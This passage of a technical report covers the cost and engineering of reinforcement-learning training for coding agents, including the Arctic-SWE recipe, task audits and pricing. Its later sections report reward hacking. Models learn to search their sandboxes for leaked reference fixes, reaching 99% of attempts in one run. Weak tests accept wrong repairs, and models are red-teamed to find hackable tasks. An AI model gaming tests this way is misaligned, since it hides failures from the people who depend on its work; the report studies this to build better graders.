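| prime-rl (Prime Intellect) | Replaces each finished attempt at once and loads new weights in the middle of attempts | Smallest example uses one GPU for training and one for generation |
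| slime (Z.ai) and Miles (RadixArk) | slime joins SGLang to the Megatron training engine and lets users write their own code for producing attempts; Miles extends it for large mixture-of-experts models | 355 billion parameters (GLM-4.5, trained with slime) |
| AReaL (Ant Group and Tsinghua University) | Separates generation from training completely and corrects for the age of the attempts | 32 billion parameters on 384 GPUs |
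| NeMo RL (NVIDIA) | Runs on anything from one GPU to thousands | Over 100 billion parameters |
| Agent Lightning (Microsoft) | Records an existing agent's calls to its model, so the agent's code needs little change | 3 billion parameters |

Agent Lightning saves the most work for a group that already has a working agent. SkyRL is the closest fit for a group that starts from published coding tasks, since Cao and colleagues have used it on DeepSWE's tasks.

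### How one slow attempt holds up a batch

Suppose 64 H100s alternate between generating attempts and training on them, with 512 attempts per update. If 511 attempts finish within ten minutes, the last takes 20, and the weight update takes another five, the cycle lasts 25 minutes and costs $105. For ten of those minutes, the 64 GPUs wait for one attempt. Without that wait, the cycle would last 15 minutes and cost $63, so the waiting adds about $8,400 over 200 updates.

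An asynchronous system could instead assign 43 of the GPUs to generation and 21 to training. The slow attempt continues while new ones start, and the trainer uses it one update later than the rest. Both groups of GPUs stay busy, and an update finishes about every 15 minutes, so the run takes 40% less time.

Adding GPUs would not fix the synchronous version, because the longest attempt would still take about as long. A GPU writes the next token for many attempts in nearly the time it needs for one. Piché and colleagues found that an H100's output from a 7-billion-parameter model rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous attempts, up to 128. Doubling the number of GPUs halves the attempts on each one, so each GPU produces fewer tokens per second.

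Fu and colleagues measured the gain from asynchronous training on mathematics and programming problems that the model answers in a single reply. They used H800s, the version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. The hours for verl are estimates based on its measured speed.

| Model size | Problems | GPUs | Hours with verl | Hours with AReaL | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Mathematics | 128 | 33.6 | 14.8 | 2.3 |
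| 7 billion | Mathematics | 192 | 52.1 | 25.4 | 2.1 |
| 14 billion | Programming | 256 | 44.4 | 21.9 | 2.0 |
| 32 billion | Programming | 384 | 46.4 | 31.1 | 1.5 |

AReaL's advertised 2.77-times speed-up is relative to its own synchronous mode, which is slower than verl. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the smallest gain still saves about 5,900 GPU-hours, or $23,000 at the H100 price, and AReaL's two modes had almost the same final scores (61.0% and 61.2%).

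AReaL and PipelineRL also load new weights without waiting for attempts to end. The generation engine pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues the same attempt, so the attempt's text comes from several versions of the model. In AReaL, this raised generation speed by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes the same technique in prime-rl.

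Piché's team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 128 H100s. It learned about twice as fast as with a synchronous system, though the team estimated the synchronous system's speed partly from smaller tests. They expect less benefit on a small cluster, where each GPU already has enough attempts to stay busy. On a very large cluster, the longest attempt and the environment's response time limit the speed. A group with a single eight-GPU machine therefore has less to gain from updating the weights mid-attempt. Its GPUs can still sit idle waiting for tests and containers, and the best measurement for that problem is Cao's 1.55-fold speed-up on real coding tasks.

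### What stale attempts cost

An attempt is stale if older weights produced it. AReaL limits staleness by refusing to start a new attempt unless

⌊(N − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + η

where N is the number of attempts started so far, including the new one, B is the number of attempts per update, i is the number of updates completed, and η is the greatest permitted age in updates. With 512 attempts per update and η = 1, at most 1,024 attempts can be running or waiting for the trainer.

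Fu and colleagues also changed the training formula. Clipping normally stops PPO and GRPO from reinforcing a token once its probability has moved a set fraction, often 20%, from what it was under the model that wrote the attempt. Suppose that model gave a useful token a probability of 0.10 and later updates have raised it to 0.20. The limit is 0.12, so the attempt can no longer reinforce that token. AReaL measures the 20% from the weights just before the current update, which puts the limit at 0.24. For a token with advantage A, it maximizes

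min[ (π / π_old) A, (π_recent / π_old) · clip(π / π_recent, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ]

where π_old, π_recent and π are the token's probabilities under the model that wrote it, the model just before the update and the model in training, and ε is the permitted fraction.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained synchronously scored 42.0% on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. With the ordinary formula, the model scored 41.8% when attempts could be one update old and 35.7% when they could be eight updates old. With the changed formula, it scored 41.0% at a limit of eight updates and 36.9% with no limit. These appear to be single runs, so a difference of a point or two means little, but removing the limit left the score about five points below that of synchronous training.

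Piché's team found a limit for synchronous systems too. Such a system can save time by generating a large batch and making several updates from it, with the data getting older at each one. Training was stable at up to 32 updates per batch and broke down at 64. To compare the methods they used the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σwᵢ)² / (N Σwᵢ²)

where wᵢ is the ratio of a sample's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, and N is the number of samples. If the two models agree, the result is 1. Four samples with ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give 0.57, so they are worth little more than two. PipelineRL stayed at about the level of a synchronous system that makes eight updates per batch, although its oldest tokens were much older, because the later part of each long answer came from recent weights.

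Studies from 2026 disagree on how serious staleness is. In *DORA* (2026), answers from the current weights passed 58.9% of the time and answers one version old passed 55.6%, but the gap fell below 0.6 points among problems of equal difficulty. Most of the gap arose because hard problems produce longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when new weights arrive. This does not show that training on much older answers is harmless. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that training becomes less stable as staleness grows, particularly late in a run, and proposes a tighter limit on the update for older tokens.

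Some systems discard the oldest attempts. For example, prime-rl drops any attempt that spans more than a set number of model versions. The longest attempts are the most likely to be dropped, although they cost the most to generate and a long-horizon agent most needs to learn from them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) proposes a more selective method that separates the age an attempt gains during generation from the age it gains while waiting for the trainer. The method counts the waiting in full but reduces the penalty for slow generation if the model has changed little meanwhile. On single-turn and multi-turn mathematics, it gave better results than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of the time savings.

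### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory that training needs. It freezes a d × k weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), where the rank r is small. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. A 5,120 × 5,120 matrix has 26.2 million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter for it has 32 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 327,680, or 1.25% as many. If that ratio holds throughout a 32-billion-parameter model, training needs about 70 gigabytes instead of 512, not counting working memory for the text. The framework also sends 0.8 gigabytes instead of 64 to the generation engine after each update.

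LoRA saves much less GPU time than memory. Generating attempts takes as much GPU time as it does without LoRA, and generation usually takes most of the time in long agent tasks. LoRA saves time in the weight update, where the trainer skips computing gradients for the frozen weights, which is about a third of the update's arithmetic.

Whether an adapter learns as much as full training is less certain. Hu and colleagues mention in passing that LoRA can reduce a model's performance. The main evidence against that is *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, a company that sells LoRA training. *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1, once the learning rate was tuned for each method.

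Their explanation is that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information per attempt. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so the rewards from DeepSWE's 102,400 attempts carry at most 12.8 kilobytes, far less than a small adapter can store. This does not extend to imitation on the scale of CoderForge, where the model learns from every token of a recorded attempt. The explanation should apply to agents as well as to mathematics, but the experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters that gave single answers, so a group planning hundreds of updates with tools would be extrapolating.

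### Renting the whole loop

Adapters are small enough that a company can load one copy of a model and train many customers' adapters on it at once. Prime Intellect, which rents out GPUs and training software, said this sharing let it charge by the token instead of by the hour.

Thinking Machines launched its service, Tinker, in October 2025. Sacra's *Thinking Machines* lists four basic calls, which generate text, compute gradients, apply the update and save the result. The customer writes the training loop around these calls and runs the harness, sandboxes and graders on ordinary computers. The customer can therefore change the training formula but must also handle masks and token records. Customers can download the trained adapter. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed models from 4 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with limits of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens per record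 depending on the model.

Serverless RL, from Weights & Biases (W&B), takes over more of the work. The customer supplies the agent's environment and reward, and W&B runs GRPO on an adapter. In May 2026, W&B's *Available models* listed only two models, a 14-billion-parameter model with a limit of 32,800 tokens and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with a limit of 262,000. At the time, W&B charged for generation and storage, but training was free during a public preview.

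Prime Intellect's customers write a settings file. The example in *Getting Started* specifies the model, the environment, the number of attempts per task and the number of GPUs. By November 2026 the company had retired its shared LoRA service and was billing by the GPU-hour, at rates shown in its command-line program. Customers therefore pay for GPUs while they wait for a slow attempt, whereas under the per-token prices listed in May, the company bore that cost. Saving the weights is off by default, so a customer who doesn't turn it on can pay for a complete run and end up with no model.

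### The price of a small run

If a coding agent starts with a 3,000-token instruction and issues 30 commands, writing 250 tokens and receiving 650 each time, the finished record has 30,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 7,500. The model rereads the record so far before each command, so its input adds up to 481,500 tokens. About 29,100 of these are new to the model, and the rest qualify for Tinker's discount on text it has already processed.

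An attempt costs about 25 cents with Qwen3.8-27B, the closest model on Tinker to the one DeepSWE used: 2.0 cents for new input, 6.3 for repeated input, 4.2 for output and 12.3 for training. A run of 50 updates, with 32 tasks per update and eight attempts per task, has 12,800 attempts and costs about $3,200. Keeping a sandbox open for 15 minutes per attempt would add $640. The table gives the cost of the same run on other models, at Tinker's prices per million tokens.

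| Model | Total parameters | New input | Repeated input | Output | Training | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | $0.45 | $0.09 | $1.34 | $1.18 | $1,300 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | $0.70 | $0.14 | $5.60 | $4.10 | $3,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | $0.60 | $0.12 | $3.60 | $4.98 | $3,200 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | $3.78 | $0.76 | $12.15 | $14.58 | $12,600 |
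| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | $6.00 | $1.20 | $25.00 | $32.00 | $23,900 |

Mixture-of-experts models are cheap for their size on Tinker because its prices rise with the number of parameters a model uses per token. A group can train an adapter for a 552-billion-parameter model for the same price as one for a 27-billion-parameter model. It can also work on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model without renting a cluster, for less than DeepSWE's GPU bill. It is unclear whether such a short run would improve models that their developers have already trained heavily on agent tasks.

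These prices depend heavily on the harness. If none of the repeated input qualifies for the discount, an attempt with Qwen3.8-27B costs 50 cents instead of 25. Some harnesses delete the model's earlier reasoning before each new command, so the 30 steps no longer form one continuous record. The trainer then has to process each step separately, along with everything before it, which raises the training charge from 12 cents to as much as $2 per attempt.

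At W&B's May prices, the same run on the 30-billion-parameter model would have cost about $650, because training was free during the preview. The cost will rise if the company starts charging for training afterward.

The customer still has to supply working tasks and graders. Prime Intellect's *models and pricing* page recommends starting with a short run on the smallest model that can run through the whole environment, because this exposes mistakes in the settings and the reward at a fraction of the cost.

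Customers are also limited to the models the provider offers. Thinking Machines retired Qwen3-32B from Tinker in June 2026, so a group can no longer repeat DeepSWE's training there from the same starting model. A government could enforce a limit on agent training through the provider, which carries out every weight update and could refuse some of them. It could not enforce the limit this way on a group that runs verl or prime-rl on its own machines.

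## Arctic-SWE: one eight-GPU machine and a carefully repaired recipe

A group that runs free training software on its own machines still has to choose dozens of settings, and the software's examples may not suit its model. In *Arctic-SWE*, published in October 2026, Liu, Wang and seven colleagues from the data company Snowflake and three American universities tested how much those choices matter. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter open-weight model, on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. Using 3,606 public coding tasks, which they left unchanged, they raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%. They used only known techniques and spent most of their effort finding out why existing recipes (the full sets of rules, settings and software fixes behind training runs) fail after a promising start.

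### One machine for training, generation and sandboxes

Two of the eight GPUs update the weights, and the other six generate attempts, each with its own copy of the model. This split left the GPUs idle less than the others the team tried. Up to 252 sandboxes run at a time on the same machine's CPUs. Each reserves only a quarter of a virtual CPU and half a gibibyte of memory, but can briefly use up to four CPUs and 16 gibibytes. They can share the machine because each sandbox has little to do while the model writes its next command. In a ten-minute measurement with more than 200 attempts running, the sandboxes together never used much more than 50 CPU cores, and the machine had 176 virtual CPUs available.

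The paper gives a running time for only one run, a reference run of 500 updates that took 251,753 seconds, or 69.93 hours:

69.93 hours × 8 GPUs = 559 GPU-hours

559 GPU-hours × $7.99 = about $4,470

Liu and colleagues do not say whether this was the run that scored 62.0%, so the cost of that result is an estimate. The best version of the model came after 340 updates, which would take 380 GPU-hours and cost about $3,000 at the reference run's 8.4 minutes per update. Another of the team's runs averaged 11.6 minutes per update over one stretch, and at that speed the cost would be $4,200. Both figures are around a tenth of DeepSWE's $36,100. The team continued the run to 800 updates, which probably cost $7,000 to $10,000 in total.

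The 500-update run produced 138,624 finished attempts at about 14.5 GPU-seconds each, compared with 5.4 GPU-minutes in DeepSWE's run. Arctic-SWE's attempts used less compute because its model, Qwen3.5-4B, has an eighth as many parameters as DeepSWE's Qwen3-32B, and its B200 GPUs are faster than DeepSWE's H100s.

The sandboxes added almost nothing to the bill, since the team was already paying for the machine. Renting 252 sandboxes separately for 70 hours, at 20 cents an hour each, would have cost about $3,500, nearly as much as the GPUs. The team calculated that if each sandbox reserved its full four processors and 16 gibibytes of memory for the whole run, the bill would be $8,100 at E2B and $11,800 at Modal. Eight shared machines from AWS would cost $1,700, but somebody would have to manage them. With a small model, a group that can run its own containers may save more than half the cost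 of a run.

### A stress test on 160 tasks

People who train models by imitation can check their software by testing whether the model can memorise a small set of examples. If it can't, something is broken. Reinforcement learning for agents had no such routine check, so Liu and colleagues made one. They picked 160 tasks from R2E-Gym, the public collection that DeepSWE used, each of which the starting model had solved at least once in four attempts. They then trained on those tasks repeatedly, with 32 tasks per update and five attempts per task, so one pass through the set took about five updates. If the recipe is sound, the model should end up solving nearly all of these tasks and keep solving them.

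The team first adapted two public examples to the model, a synchronous one from SkyRL and an asynchronous one from Prime Intellect's prime-rl. Both raised the success rate to about 70% and seemed to work for the first few passes, but later became unstable. With the SkyRL settings, success fell to 36.2% at update 29, when the share of attempts in which the model submitted its work dropped from 96% to 61%. Success recovered within two updates. With the prime-rl settings, success collapsed by the eleventh pass.

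These failures show what an outside group can expect when it adapts a published example to a newer model. They don't establish that either framework is poor, since Prime Intellect wrote its example for a 30-billion-parameter model, the Arctic-SWE team made the adaptations, and Arctic-SWE itself is built on prime-rl.

Liu and colleagues argue that instability matters even for groups that never train on so few tasks. Let q be the share of solvable tasks that the model currently solves, g the rate at which it learns the others, and λ the rate at which it loses the ones it has. Then

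dq/du = g(1 − q) − λq

where u counts updates, and q settles at g / (g + λ). If g is 10% per pass and λ is 2%, the success rate levels off at 0.10 / 0.12 = 83%, however long the run lasts. If such tasks make up half of a larger collection, the leak costs at least eight points there too, and adding more tasks does not repair it. The formula assumes constant rates, which a recipe that collapses after ten good passes plainly does not have. It explains why a leaky recipe has a ceiling but cannot predict where a real run will end up.

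### What each repair did

The team repaired the recipe in stages and repeated the stress test after each one.

| Recipe | Success on the 160 tasks | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| SkyRL example, adapted | About 70% | Sudden drops, one of them to 36.2% |
| prime-rl example, adapted | About 70% | Collapsed by pass 11 |
| Reward only for valid completion | 74.5% | Began to collapse at pass 42 |
| The same, with checks on raw output | About 80%, with a peak of 87.3% | No collapse |
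| The same, with repairs to the engines and scheduling | 93.0% in passes 100–150, 95.8% in passes 200–230 | No collapse |

Liu and colleagues changed the reward first. When a model makes a formatting mistake, harnesses often explain the error and let it continue. If the attempt then succeeds, training reinforces the mistake along with everything else. Liu and colleagues removed this help during training. Issuing a malformed command, repeating a tool call or hitting a limit ended the attempt with a reward of 0, and the model had to submit its work explicitly to earn anything. The recipe also trained on these failures, whereas DeepSWE had left out attempts that hit a limit.

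Formatting errors nevertheless came back around the 42nd pass. The cause was the parser, which turns the model's raw text into a command and silently corrects mistakes before the harness can detect them. The team wrote 13 malformed turns and fed them to the public frameworks. prime-rl still executed a command for 8 of them, slime and Miles for 10 each, and SkyRL for 7 of the 10 that applied to it. One turn gave the same parameter twice, and most parsers kept the second value, so a request to list files became a command to delete a folder. The team's own reward rule accepted 6 of the 13. A check on the raw text caught all of them, and training stopped collapsing.

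The other repairs dealt with differences between the model that writes an attempt and the model that learns from it. Some layers of Qwen3.5 keep a running summary of the text and update it at every token. The generation engine rounded this summary to 16 bits after each token, while the training engine kept 32 bits, so the two engines drifted apart over a long attempt even when their weights were identical. To measure the drift, the team averaged ω − ln ω − 1 over all tokens, where ω is a token's probability in the training engine divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The measure is 0 if the probabilities agree and about 0.005 if they differ by 10%. More precise arithmetic in the sensitive places reduced the average from about 0.0003 to 0.00012 without slowing generation.

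A generation engine also stores intermediate results for the text it has already read. When new weights arrive in the middle of an attempt, the stored results still come from the old weights. Piché's team had reused such results in PipelineRL and found little harm on single answers. Liu and colleagues tested attempts of about 32,000 tokens and found that results ten updates old shifted the model's next-token probabilities 5.7 times as much as numerical noise did. Their recipe therefore discards the stored results after every update and has the engine reread each unfinished attempt.

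The last problem was scheduling. The software assigned attempts to the six generating GPUs without regard to how busy each one was, and one GPU at one point had 186 requests while the others had 8. Training on a task has to wait until all its attempts finish, so the overloaded GPU delayed whole groups of attempts until they were too old to use. After the team began sending each group to the least busy GPU, discarded attempts fell from 27 per update to fewer than one, and an update took 11.6 minutes instead of 22. At the median price that is $12 instead of $23, so over 340 updates the fix would save about $3,800, as much as the whole run is likely to have cost.

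The stress test measured these last three repairs only in combination, so its results don't show which mattered most. The paper also describes the final recipe as the raw-output check plus the system repairs, but a rerun of the raw-output recipe with those repairs stayed below 60%, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Either some other setting differed, or two runs of nearly the same recipe can produce very different results.

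### The repaired recipe on unchanged tasks

The team then trained on all 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks in its set, with their original descriptions and tests. The model attempted tasks in groups of eight, and each update used 128 attempts from groups with mixed results. At the start, about half of all attempts were wasted because every attempt in their group received the same reward. To reduce this waste, the team retired a task once the model solved it in all eight attempts of a group, or failed every attempt in three consecutive groups. In a closely related run, the share of wasted attempts fell from 49% in the first 100 updates to 20% in updates 401 to 500.

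The score of 62.0% came at update 340. The team tested a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) on SWE-bench Verified every 20 updates and chose the best one using those same scores. The average between updates 300 and 500 was 58.4%, a gain of 11 points over the starting model, compared with 14.6 for the best checkpoint. The same model's rise from 25.0% to 38.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which the team did not use to choose checkpoints, supports the gain.

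The closest comparison is *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research Montréal. It used the same starting model, the same kind of machine and the same split of GPUs, and reached 61.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Its method generates new tasks during training to match what the model can currently learn from. Arctic-SWE trained on 43,520 attempts, about a sixth of FrogNano's 256,000.

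That ratio overstates the saving somewhat because it leaves out attempts that the Arctic-SWE software generated but discarded. The 500-update run finished 277 attempts per update but trained on only 128. At that rate, 340 updates would need about 94,000 attempts, more than a third of FrogNano's total. FrogNano's figure is also incomplete because it omits the attempts Kim's team used to measure how hard each new task was. Liu and colleagues call these totals nominal.

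When Kim and colleagues trained on real tasks instead of generated ones, they reached 48.0% with about 300 tasks and 53.4% with 1,500 from two public collections, according to Liu and colleagues. The repaired recipe reached 62.0%, also on real tasks. The two teams used different tasks, task counts and harnesses, so the recipe may not account for the whole difference. Still, training on real tasks evidently can produce much higher scores than FrogNano's own comparison suggested.

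### When the tests reward wrong repairs

Publishers of task collections usually check that a task's tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix. Liu and colleagues ran this check on 21,099 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, and 17,861 passed. In 1,652 of the rejected tasks, the reference fix did not pass the task's tests.

The usual check tries only two versions of the code, so it cannot show whether the tests would also accept a wrong repair. To find out, the team gave an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B, another Alibaba model, the description, the tests, the reference fix and a shell. The agent wrote plausible but wrong repairs from the description alone, then ran them through the same grader that training uses. For 5,351 of the 17,861 tasks, or 30%, a wrong repair earned full reward. The agent also wrote correct repairs that differed from the reference fix,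 and for 3,143 tasks it found that the tests required a detail the description did not specify.

In a task from the image library Pillow, the test checks too little. The description specifies a function that inverts black-and-white images, but the only test that counts toward the reward calls the function and ignores the result, so a repair that returns the image unchanged earns a reward of 1. Another task, from a Microsoft cloud tool, has a test that is too strict. The description specifies adding a missing option to the help text, but a repair that only does this fails because the test requires the function to return the text as well as print it.

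| Outcome of the audit | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accept a wrong repair | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests reject a correct repair | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Tests check something else | 885 | 5.0% |
| Reference fix does not fully solve the problem | 926 | 5.2% |
| Other errors | 56 | 0.3% |
| Kept, description unchanged | 6,267 | 35.1% |
| Kept, description rewritten to state what the tests require | 1,233 | 6.9% |

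The audit kept 7,500 tasks, or 42%. It kept 59% of the tasks checked from R2E-Gym, 40% from Scale-SWE and 34% from SWE-rebench V2. The agent based its verdicts on repairs it ran, but a model decided which repairs were wrong, and no second reviewer checked the rewritten descriptions.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) independently reached a similar conclusion with a stricter method. Rajan had a model attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and counted a task as hackable if a repair passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on the same inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, so the rate depends heavily on the attacker. Both attackers saw part of the reference fix, labelled as the answer to avoid. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. Different behaviour is not always wrong,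 and a Sonnet 5.5 repair differed from the reference fix on a case mentioned in the task description in only 21.8% of tasks.

Rajan found that 2 to 4 of 16 R2E-Gym tasks were hackable, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' rate of 28% for that collection, though the sample is small. He also examined recorded R2E-Gym attempts that had passed the tests and that another team had then used for fine-tuning. Among 485 accepted repairs that did not match the reference fix, a model reviewer judged 5.4% to be wrong. The tests therefore accepted fairly few wrong repairs in ordinary use, even though a determined attacker could fool some of them.

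Mistakes do more harm in reinforcement learning. In one Arctic-SWE run with a 9-billion-parameter model, the sandboxes accidentally left the reference fix within reach. The model searched for it in about 5% of attempts at update 10 and 99% by update 200. In evaluation, a 27-billion-parameter model also took shortcuts in 19 of 60 trials when its sandbox was unprotected. Liu and colleagues blocked such access in both training and testing, which tends to lower their scores relative to those of less careful teams.

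### What better graders added

To test whether auditing the tasks leads to a better model, the team trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on the 7,500 curated tasks and another on 7,500 tasks that had passed the usual check, most of which had failed the audit. Both sets had the same mix of collections. The curated set gave higher scores on SWE-bench Verified at all five checkpoints they compared. By update 250, the model had mastered 35.3% of the curated tasks and 23.8% of the others. Some of the advantage could come from other differences between the tasks, since rejected tasks may also be harder or odder in ways unrelated to the tests.

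A second experiment avoids that objection. The team had the same Qwen3.8-27B agent strengthen the 5,351 test sets that had accepted wrong repairs, and 4,909 of the new sets passed a final check against the reference fix and the original faulty code. The team then trained two models on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new. The model trained with the new tests scored higher at every checkpoint. It scored 59.1% after 200 updates, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350. By update 250, the model with the new tests also appeared to have mastered fewer tasks, 29.0% compared with 40.9%, as expected if the old tests had been passing wrong repairs.

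Strengthening tests with a model is cheap but error-prone. The agent typically needed about 30 steps per task. Generating an attempt of that length costs around 12 cents at Tinker's prices for Qwen3.8-27B, so all 5,351 tasks would cost roughly $700. If the original audit took similar effort per task, it would add about $2,200. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, which is about $39,000 at $200,000 a year. Even after that work, he found a way to pass 23 of 100 sampled tasks with an incorrect fix.

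Rajan's experiments also show why every new test has to be run. In his repair procedure, 61.9% of the model-written tests failed on the correct fix. In one run, a second model judged that the new tests blocked the known wrong fixes on 7 of 8 hackable tasks, but execution confirmed only 1. The Arctic-SWE team did run its new tests on the reference fix. It only later added a check that the tests reject a specific shortcut, and applied it to 20 tasks. The 3.6-point advantage therefore comes from imperfect repairs, with an unknown number of the strengthened test sets still accepting wrong fixes.

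Weak tests may not always do so much damage. Rajan cites an experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in which leaky tests changed the trained model's score by only 0.20 points. The difference may be because short exercises leave less room for partial fixes than a large repository does, but no one has compared the two directly.

The final models combine the repaired recipe with the curated tasks. In the table, SWE-bench Pro V2 is the repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro. Its Python column covers Python tasks, and Python is the only language in the training tasks.

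| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Pro V2 | Pro V2, Python only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, starting model | 47.4% | 25.0% | 37.9% | 46.6% |
| Trained on unchanged R2E-Gym | 62.0% | 38.3% | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| Trained on curated tasks | 65.0% | 38.3% | 59.7% | 68.1% |
| FrogNano, retested by Liu and colleagues | 60.4% | 37.0% | 56.8% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, starting model | 56.2% | 31.9% | 48.8% | 56.5% |
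| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 65.7% | 39.6% | 70.2% | 74.9% |

For the smaller model, curation added three points each on SWE-bench Verified and the Python problems of Pro V2, but nothing on the full versions of SWE-bench Pro. The repaired recipe had already added 14.6 points on Verified and 13.3 on Pro. The team trained the 9-billion-parameter model on a larger set that included the strengthened tasks and changed two other settings at the same time, so we can't tell from its result which change helped.

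### How much of the gain is expertise

Liu and colleagues present the study as evidence that a strong recipe matters more than elaborate work on data. The details that matter in a recipe are hard to learn from a paper, because an algorithm's name leaves most of them unspecified. The team's comparisons on R2E-Gym suggest how much small choices can affect results. Averaging over attempts instead of over tokens lowered the score by 3.4 points. Dividing by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, lowered it by 1.7 points on average and left the model at 42.3% at one checkpoint. The team regards differences below about two points as noise.

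A penalty for long attempts did far more damage. The score climbed to 60.0% at update 250, then fell to 20.3% a hundred updates later. Yet FrogNano successfully used a length penalty that applies only to attempts that solve the task, and an earlier Arctic-SWE recipe with another form of penalty reached 61.4%. Whether such a setting helps depends on the rest of the recipe, so a newcomer can't simply combine settings that worked in different papers.

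Kim and colleagues found a similar dependence before any training. In the harness that comes with R2E-Gym, Qwen3.5-4B solved 8.3% of SWE-bench Verified, because about 96% of its attempts reached the turn limit. In a simpler harness with five familiar tools, it solved 37.2%. That 29-point gain is about twice what Arctic-SWE's training added. MiniMax-M2.5, a much larger model, scored 66.5% in both harnesses. A group that didn't know this could have spent its budget training a small model to cope with a bad interface.

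Some failures don't show up in the metrics a team normally watches. In the run on curated tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model peaked at update 250 and then lost 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified over the next 200 updates, although its reported training reward barely moved. The reward calculation assumed that the model could still solve every retired task. When the team retested a sample of those tasks, the success rate had fallen from about 95% at update 350 to 85% at update 500. The 9-billion-parameter model didn't show this forgetting under the same settings. In an earlier run, the step that removes reference fixes from the sandboxes failed silently. The team noticed after 240 updates, which would cost about $2,100 in GPU time at the reference run's pace.

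The environments need the same attention during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its environments before training, then made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single run as the model found new weaknesses. Among the public collections, the paper reports R2E-Gym tasks with empty descriptions and SWE-rebench V2 tasks that revealed the names of hidden tests.

Learning all this cost much more than the final successful run. The comparisons of settings on R2E-Gym took about a dozen full runs. If each lasted 500 updates, they used around 6,700 GPU-hours and cost $54,000, some 18 times the estimate for the 62.0% result. The stress tests and curation experiments cost extra. The paper does not report staff time, but one month from each of the nine authors, at $200,000 a year, would cost $150,000.

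A second group can now read the settings in the paper's appendices and skip many of those experiments, so this kind of expertise becomes a weaker barrier each time someone publishes it. It remains a barrier because parts of the recipe are specific to one model. The numerical repairs depend on the unusual layers in Qwen3.5, and the raw-output check depends on that model's command format. The stress test carries over most easily, though a group with a different model could use it only to detect a problem, not to find the fix.

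Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their comparisons use a single run per setting, that they tested only one harness, and that they chose checkpoints using the same benchmark problems on which they report results. The better-graded tasks led consistently across checkpoints, which makes chance a less likely explanation for that result, but successive checkpoints of one run are not independent. Their contrast between recipe and data also depends on the data being free, since other researchers had already built the working containers and tests for the 3,606 tasks.

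The GPU bill was also low in large part because the starting model was already capable. Qwen3.5-4B scored 47.4% before the team began training it, higher than the 42.2% DeepSWE reached after $36,100 of training on a model eight times as large. Alibaba had probably already trained Qwen3.5-4B to use tools, though Kim and colleagues note that its public documentation does not establish whether it had been trained with an interface like theirs. The $3,000 to $4,200 estimate therefore covers only improving a model that already worked as an agent.

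## SPROUT and SWE-MILE: how cost rises with the length of the task

Arctic-SWE's cost was also low because its tasks were fairly short. Each attempt was limited to 100 turns, each consisting of a command from the model and the result, and to a record of 131,072 tokens. Cost rises faster than task length. Each attempt at a longer task costs more because the model writes more text and rereads a longer record before every command, and the sandbox and tests run for longer. A team also needs more attempts, because fewer of them succeed and the single reward at the end is spread over more decisions.

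### What a longer attempt costs

If a record starts with s tokens and grows by a tokens per turn, a model that takes T turns reads

sT + aT(T − 1) / 2

tokens in total, so for long attempts the reading grows with the square of the number of turns. The coding agent priced earlier at Tinker's rates started with 3,000 tokens, added 900 per turn and stopped after 30 turns, reading 481,500 tokens. At 120 turns it would read 6.8 million, 14 times as many. Tinker's discount for repeated text softens the increase, but an attempt with Qwen3.8-27B would still cost $1.64 instead of 25 cents, or 6.6 times as much for four times the length.

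Token counts from real tasks follow the same pattern. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Arctic-SWE's, despite the shared surnames) reports results for Qwen3.8-27B on several benchmarks. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model averaged 31 tool calls and 0.9 million tokens per attempt. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long coding tasks that is unrelated to the agent of the same name, it averaged 142 calls and 19.2 million tokens, which is 4.6 times as many calls and 21 times as many tokens.

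Sandbox time can rise even faster. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed attempts to fix a single issue and to write a whole software package from a specification.

| Average per attempt | Repairing an issue | Writing a package |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 47 | 112 |
| Generating text | 5.4 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Running the model's commands | 50 seconds | 9.9 minutes |
| Final tests | 9 seconds | 5 minutes |

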